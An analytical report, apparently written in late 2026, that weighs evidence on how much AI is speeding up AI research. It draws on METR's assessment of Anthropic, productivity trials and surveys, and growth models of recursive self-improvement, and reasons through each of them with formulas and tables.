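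Kokotajlo replied that companies are close to automating the whole research process, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly after that. His reply works only if AI can automate research while it still has those weaknesses. Even Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models are less productive because they lack some basic learning abilities.

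Patel had also observed earlier, in *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, that leads in AI have been surprisingly short-lived, with the top three companies changing places every few months. If the loop were already strong, better AI would give its owner a compounding advantage, and the leader should pull away. Jack Clark of Anthropic answered that all the frontier companies were speeding up their own developers with AI, but that "it's not very neat". The changing order is only weak evidence against a strong loop, though, because rivals with about equally good AI would all speed up together, and because ideas and staff move between companies.

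### What the agents can reach

Amdahl's law assumes that AI does its share of the work as well as people would. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) considers what happens if AI can make only the easier discoveries. In the model, possible improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply and quickly but only up to a certain height, while people are slower but can reach the whole tree.

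Let $\lambda$ be the share of apples within the robot's reach. Let $x_H$ and $x_A$ be the money spent on people and on AI agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ the rates at which that money finds apples. Then

$$\text{share of apples left}=e^{-r_Hx_H}\left[(1-\lambda)+\lambda e^{-r_Ax_A}\right]$$

People pick from the whole tree, so the factor for their picking multiplies everything in the brackets. Inside the brackets, $1-\lambda$ stands for the high apples, which agents can't reach, and the other term stands for the low ones, which dwindle as the company spends on agents. Suppose half the apples are low and a dollar spent on agents finds those five times as fast as a dollar spent on people. The company does best by spending only on agents until they have picked three quarters of the low apples, or 37.5% of the total. People would have picked about 24% for the same money. After that, so few low apples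 remain that another dollar finds more apples if spent on people, and the company switches back to them.

The agents have put the company ahead, but afterwards people find the same proportion of the remaining apples per dollar as before. A new generation of AI therefore gives progress a one-time jump rather than a lasting acceleration. Frequent releases could make many such jumps look like a smooth trend.

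The model also gives reason to doubt how much the workforce of copies that Eth and Davidson describe could achieve, at least until the copies can do everything human researchers do. A million robots of the same height would pick the apples on the low branches faster, but none could reach the higher ones. Cunningham and Shetty write that "two agents are not as good as two humans". Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

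The evidence that Cunningham and Shetty collected in spring 2026 fits this view fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Most of these changes adjusted existing settings. Karpathy had not found them himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

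In a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's quality as fast as possible, people have made deeper improvements than AI systems. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, an optimisation method invented by people, reduced the time by 21%, and other developers have since used it to train much larger models. Two improvements contributed by AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems, because Muon arrived when the record was still over half an hour and there was more time left to save.

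Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could advance an already well-optimised algorithm by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work. Stronger AI systems have come out since, and they can presumably do more. The model allows for this, and it can produce a self-sustaining loop. Each round of improvements makes the next AI more capable, and if enough others lie just beyond AI's current ability, each gain in capability leads to a bigger one. For this to happen, each doubling of AI's time horizon would have to improve its research enough to produce more than one doubling in the next generation.

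The outcome depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered. The model leaves out the help that AI gives people, who might find the harder improvements faster with it.

### Research without a score

Most benchmarks of AI research give the agent a number to improve, which makes it hard to see how well agents do the rest of a researcher's job. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a number in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent had to answer each question and write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same problems, graded the results as they would conference submissions.

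One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips for experiments. The authors gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, and both scores were clear rejections.

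The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. One tried a few signals inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

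Feedback didn't help much. Both agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent, so a lack of resources probably doesn't explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own software, and saw most of the same problems. That agent spent its budget too quickly, however, and ran out in just over two days.

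Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway progress is imminent. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of frontier development is open-ended. If most progress comes from making models larger and fixing what breaks, as Anthropic argues, then agents that are good at engineering could speed it up a great deal.

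One of their results suggests a way past the problem. The AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If AI can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could train agents to do better research by using its verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. The experiment can't show whether AI has this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

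### Temporary spurts

If agents are much better at work they can check, the research loop could accelerate only part of AI. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help to optimise algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The loop depends only on the narrow ones, so AI could improve faster at finding efficient algorithms while its ability to manage a company or work in a messy organisation improved at the old pace. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it mainly in software, mathematics and similar fields. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress come from the same fields, so we can't tell from them whether broader abilities have sped up as well.

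Even a narrow acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only the first. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original, and another tenfold gain cuts it only to 50.5%. The second process then uses nearly all the compute, and progress almost stops unless AI can improve it too.

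Some algorithms also have a limit on how efficient they can become. If a program already reaches half of a chip's theoretical maximum performance, further improvements can at most double its efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. While it lasts, progress can meet their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and the trend line alone doesn't show when the spurt will end. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* had argued this less formally, predicting periods of acceleration in a loop that "could easily peter out". In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) also expected AI coding tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress at the frontier, but not a runaway.

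Progress could also fall between a spurt and a runaway. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity at any finite date. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, the second six and the third four, with the $n$th taking $12/n$ months. Each doubling is quicker than the last, so progress would leave the old trend far behind. But the total time grows without limit as the doublings add up, so capability would never become infinite.

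Defenders of the loop reply that the boundary between narrow and broad can move. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes companies that hire experts to turn pieces of professional work, such as buying a foreign firm with borrowed money, into simulated tasks with criteria for success. AI developers buy thousands of these tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI agents increasingly help to build them. As a result, more of the work in the economy can be checked, though invertedpassion still expects the resulting AI to be much better at some things than others.

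Progress on narrow tasks could also lead to broader progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. That would remove much of the need to turn each kind of work into a scored task first. But a discovery of that size may require open-ended search, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up too early on that sort of search.

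## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The best direct evidence on the strength of the research loop is METR's November 5, 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, at the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considers this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

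### What METR measured

METR interviewed about 15 members of Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data included scores for models that Anthropic had never released, which METR could date by the day most employees got access to them, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). That date matters because a model can help build its successor long before its own public release. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

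The main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's in-house index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

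When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so some of its apparent acceleration may not be real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI's share alone would raise it to 1.8 times the old rate.

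Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was mostly helping people work faster, and METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

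### Reasons for doubt

Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not settle the question, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers can check the AECI trend, which is public, but they have to take the 80% figure, the more important claim for the research loop, on trust because the reasons for it are unpublished.

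Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that the company planned to go public later the same month, in what could be the largest share offering ever. A company whose product speeds up its own research may attract investors, but it may also seem like one that governments should restrain, so it isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred.

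METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. The check would have been useful because shifting compute from safety to capabilities could speed up progress without any help from AI.

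A rival explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on the public ECI roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's progress shows a similar pattern in late 2025, when the slope suddenly doubled, with a nearly straight line on either side. Each company sped up once, at a different time, rather than the industry's frontier speeding up twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

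This fits METR's finding that other factors were important in late 2025, and it would also help explain why the acceleration shrinks when all developers are included. METR answers that AI has since become the main reason for the faster pace, but its reasons for thinking so are redacted. We can't tell from the trend line which account is right, because a year of scores is too short to show whether the line is straight or still bending upwards.

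The arrival of Mythos, a class of model larger than Anthropic's Opus models, also makes the trend harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and then continued at the old rate. Unreleased models' scores are evidence against this. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. In that case AI may be helping, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

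Even if the AECI trend is correct, it covers only work with clear instructions and gradable results. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes it harder to measure how much the best models have improved.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public estimates had been lower. In April 2026 it said AI's effect on the pace of its progress was "well short of" a doubling and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. In its August risk report it said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains.

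METR also read the private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

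The difference between 1.97 and two is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it drew attention because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. The company counts the threshold as met when its overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation could plausibly be the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

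By November Anthropic had moved closer to this view, telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz lists the estimates that came out in between: at least 1.5 with the release of Opus 5.5, about 1.7 with a later Haiku model, and about 1.9 once METR added unreleased models. The rise partly reflects new data, so it isn't a measured month-to-month increase in speed.

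### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their growth rates, $g_C$ and $g_A$, add up, and better research raises only $g_A$. If overall progress becomes $m$ times as fast while compute grows as before, algorithmic progress must become $s$ times as fast, where

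$$g_C+s\,g_A=m\,(g_C+g_A)\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=m+(m-1)\frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

For a doubling, $s$ is two plus the ratio of compute growth to algorithmic growth. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the supply of chips, $s$ is 3.1 if algorithmic efficiency triples each year and 2.5 if it grows tenfold. Cotra similarly suggests 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

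Cotra then assumes that labour, $L$, and experiment compute, $K$, are about equally important for finding better algorithms:

$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress}\propto L^{1/2}K^{1/2}$$

AI adds to labour but not to the supply of chips. To double the rate of algorithmic progress through labour alone, AI has to quadruple $L$, and to triple the rate, it has to multiply $L$ by nine. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore corresponds to a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

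Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies the two formulas to METR's central figure and the two other figures that METR would not find surprising. Its results rest on the assumption that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall acceleration | Algorithmic speed-up needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
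| 2 times | 2.5 to 3.1 times | 6.3 to 9.5 times |
| 3 times | 4.0 to 5.2 times | 16 to 27 times |

These are the uplifts needed when progress first speeds up. Sustaining the faster pace takes a larger uplift, because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset the rising difficulty. Staff still grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to make up the difference and maintain the new pace.

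Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort both used to triple each year, and AI then doubles the speed of algorithmic progress. Efficiency now grows ninefold a year, so research effort must also grow ninefold a year to sustain that pace. Staff and chips still provide a threefold increase, so AI must provide another threefold increase. Because labour has a weight of only one half in research effort, AI must multiply labour ninefold a year to do this. The labour uplift from AI starts at 4 and would have to reach 10 after five months and 36 after a year.

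Cotra estimates an uplift of about 10 today, after several months of AI speeding up progress, and calls the number very uncertain. By the same logic, it could easily be much higher. If algorithmic progress had tripled in speed instead of doubling, the uplift in the example would start at 9 and reach 56 after five months. An uplift that large is hard to believe, so either algorithmic progress has sped up by a factor closer to two or difficulty rises more slowly than in the example.

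Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and therefore being able to think, read, talk and write ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration. It differs from giving every researcher the output of a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way and can't do in one day what one person can do in ten days.

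In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the match with the calculated figure of 10 surprisingly good, but it is weak support. Brinsa notes that people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The calculation could also have produced a much lower or higher number under reasonable assumptions.

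The inference also depends on AI having caused the acceleration. If a better training method made progress easier, the same researchers could have sped up without any uplift from AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks reinforcement learning caused some of the recent speed-up in this way. He takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that automated research would then keep accelerating.

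### What developers say and what the clock says

Self-reports of this kind have been wrong even about the direction of the effect. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers work on their own projects and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

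That result is out of date because the tools predate most coding agents, and METR believes programmers gained more from AI by early 2026. It tried to measure how much more in a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning participants (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

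METR does not trust these numbers, because AI had become too useful for people to give up. Some programmers refused to take part, since they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

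METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The difference comes from what people use AI to do. If a researcher uses it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but the dashboard isn't important to the project, the work has become much faster and only slightly more valuable.

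Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged themselves in the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial found that it was slowing programmers down. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey and the trial involved different people and addressed different questions. The survey sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

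In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a much smaller survey, answered by fewer than 20 of its staff, to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Anthropic's output figures

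Anthropic's production data shows larger changes than any trial. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. That share doesn't directly measure how much faster engineers work, because even engineers who have AI write all their code save no time if checking it takes as long as writing it themselves.

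The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Claude Mythos Preview had raised productivity about fourfold, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

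Scores on tests of the models themselves have risen even faster. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the goal and the scoring are fixed in advance, and AI is best suited to tasks of that sort.

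The gains in research judgement are smaller. In Anthropic's test of next steps after a researcher's detour, the best model's win rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Claude also outperformed two human researchers in one longer project, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

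Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what eight times as much code means for a researcher's total output. Kwa (2026) supposes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. If $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ the share of time that went into it, then under a standard economic model the researcher's total output rises by

$$U=M^{\beta}=8^{0.5}\approx2.8$$

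Kwa shows that the uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for code output to rise eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their day coding, and a speedup of less than five times is enough. The uplift is between 2.7 and 3 in both cases.

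An eightfold rise in code also rules out the tightest bottleneck, in which code is worthless without a matching amount of other work. In that case, researchers would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code, even if AI wrote it instantly.

But people don't always spend their time where it helps research most. Kwa admits that writing code with AI is fun, and that METR's staff write many barely useful programs that nobody would have written by hand. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 if he takes 1.8 as a middle value and assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than critical code. His overall guess is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his model.

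### Why the measures differ so much

An eightfold rise in code, a 12-fold gain in self-reported speed and a 1.9-fold rise in the growth of AECI could all be accurate, because each measures a different stage of the work. The gain shrinks at every stage because each stage also depends on some input that AI has not increased. The table shows how Anthropic's code figure carries through the stages, assuming that half of a researcher's time goes into code, labour and experiment compute have equal weight, and training compute grows as before.

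| Stage | Taking code at face value | Allowing for wordier AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Overall speed of AI progress | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |

Eight times as much code therefore produces an acceleration of 20% to 40%. Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its progress, which is consistent with its engineers having become more than twice as productive. Kwa makes the same point with slightly different weights, estimating that doubling the overall speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5 per researcher, not counting growth in compute. Cotra's figure is higher because it is for doubling all progress, including the part that comes from bigger training runs.

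The table also leaves a gap to explain, since METR put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 in October. Timing probably explains some of the gap. Code per engineer was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the spring, so it was likely even higher by autumn. AI also helps with more than code, but Kwa calculates that a 1.3-fold gain on everything else would raise his estimate only from 2.8 to 3.2, still far below an uplift of 10. Either AI's help must have grown very quickly over the summer, or a good part of the acceleration must have had other causes.

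Self-reports can also mislead because people tend to count the time a task would have taken without AI, even if nobody would have done it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but without AI the company would probably have tolerated the errors, so it did not save four years of work. As AI makes more such jobs worthwhile, the gap between reported speedups and research progress will grow.

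### Better ways to measure it

METR advises companies to ask staff about value instead of speed, and to put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains less generously than users do. It would also like to survey the same people repeatedly, so that it could compare one year's predictions with the next year's answers. Another proposal is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month and then, with some probability, actually take it away.

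Trials could also be made more reliable. METR suggests short, intensive experiments with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI, or a fixed set of tasks that participants can't choose themselves. It also considered assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop participants from holding back selected tasks, but even more AI enthusiasts would refuse to take part.

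Companies already have data that would narrow the range. Kwa wants them to track the quality of code as well as its length. A record of how researchers divide their time would also help. If researchers now spend much less time coding, AI has made coding very fast and other work has become the bottleneck, but if they spend more time on it, the gain per hour is smaller than the eightfold rise.

None of this helps outsiders if the company can withhold the results. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, but Anthropic could still refuse individual requests and decide what the public saw. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could show other labs how to go faster. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the unredacted version and backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena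 the company for it.

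## Whether research gains outrun rising difficulty

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace may not keep rising. With staff and chips fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if better AI speeds up research more than rising difficulty slows it. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a condition on three quantities that companies could, in principle, measure.

### When people do all the research

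The derivation starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which people do all the research. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $L$ the number of researchers. The speed of discovery is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Chan and colleagues use the same equation for automated research. As before, $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help, and $\beta$ how quickly discoveries get harder as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency:

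$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0, a fixed staff improves the algorithms by the same percentage every year. If $\beta$ is 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. Without more staff, growth could accelerate only if $\beta$ were negative, so that each discovery made later ones easier. Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who found the opposite across several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

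Growth stays steady when the staff grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The top and bottom of the fraction then grow at the same rate, so $\lambda g_L=\beta g_A$, where $g_L$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of staff and efficiency. Therefore

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

In Eth and Davidson's argument, this $r$ is the return to research that determines whether progress fizzles or explodes. Economists can use the equation to estimate $r$ from two historical growth rates, without knowing $\lambda$ or $\beta$ separately. If efficiency and staff both double every year, $r$ is 1.

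### Adding AI to the model

Once AI contributes to research, better algorithms also add to the research effort by producing a more capable model. The strength of this effect depends on two more quantities. The first, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, is how much a model's ECI score rises when the algorithms improve. The second, the response of research effort to capability, is how much more research a company gets done with a higher-scoring model. Research effort here combines people, AI and experiment compute in one number.

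Both responses are elasticities, which compare percentage changes. A percentage change in an ECI score means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary, so Cunningham and colleagues define capability as $e^{\text{ECI}}$, which multiplies by about 2.7 with each extra point. A different scale would raise one elasticity and lower the other by the same factor, so the choice of scale doesn't affect the result.

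Let $c$ be the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency and $u$ the response of research effort to capability. Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. In Jones's equation, the speed of discovery then rises by $1-\beta$ percent. With AI in the loop, capability also rises by $c$ percent, research effort by $uc$ percent and the speed of discovery by another $\lambda uc$ percent. The growth rate of efficiency increases only if discovery speeds up by more than the 1% that efficiency has gained:

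$$(1-\beta)+\lambda uc>1$$

Subtracting $1-\beta$ from both sides and dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$\underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{\beta}}_{\text{return to research}}\times\underbrace{u}_{\text{effort per unit of capability}}\times\underbrace{c}_{\text{capability per unit of efficiency}}>1$$

Eth and Davidson's condition, a return above 1, is a special case. If AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the automated workforce, $u\times c$ equals 1 and only the return matters. While people still do much of the work, doubling efficiency falls far short of doubling research effort, so a return above 1 is not enough. The loop could therefore be too weak for an explosion today and still produce one after full automation.

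### Where the 15% threshold comes from

For the return, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes it 1. For the response of capability, they take the slope of ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute, which is about 6.5. Doubling the compute adds $6.5\times\ln 2$, or about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The condition becomes

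$$u>\frac{1}{1\times 6.5}\approx 0.15$$

With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that a given research effort can produce. To keep growth steady, the 4.5 points that come with the doubling must double the research effort, which is roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

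The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over 16 points falls short of this:

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.09$$

At 9% per point, the three terms multiply to 0.56. Even this figure is high, because it assumes that total research effort grows as much as engineers' productivity. If labour and experiment compute each have a weight of one half, a fourfold gain in labour productivity only doubles research effort. The gain per point then falls to about 4%, and the product to 0.28.

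The weakest input is the estimate of how much research effort responds to AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for it, so they solve for the value it would need to have. It can be estimated indirectly from spending. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. The response to capability is then the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a factor for how well smarter models substitute for more copies. Older estimates put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, running AI would have to take up at least half of the research budget if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15.

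No company has published that share, though it may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so the fraction must have been 1% or less at the start.

The return of 1 is also partly a guess. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, and nobody outside the companies knows how to weight staff against experiment compute. If efficiency across the whole training process instead grows tenfold a year, as one estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, the return rises to 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which the engineers' 9% would exceed. Only the capability response has much data behind it, and even that estimate relies on the assumption that an algorithmic gain is worth the same whatever the size of the training run.

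### A tenfold uplift

Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold labour uplift at Anthropic is much larger than the engineers' figure. Neither Cotra nor Cunningham and colleagues put it into the condition, but the sum is short. With Cotra's own assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, ten times the labour raises research effort by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 times. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must have gained all of this within

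$$6.5\times\ln\sqrt{10}\approx 7.5\ \text{ECI points}$$

Anthropic's models improved by far more than that, at a pace of about 29 points a year on the AECI in the year to October 2026. Davidson describes the gain over the same period as "about two years' worth of progress", or 30 points at the earlier pace of 15 points a year. For each uplift, the table shows the largest gain in points at which it would still meet the threshold, assuming a return of 1.

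| Labour uplift | Limit if labour is half of research effort | Limit if labour is all of it | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Kwa's guess) | 3 points | 6 points | 16 points |
| 4 times (Anthropic's engineers) | 4.5 points | 9 points | 16 points |
| 10 times (Cotra) | 7.5 points | 15 points | about 29 points |

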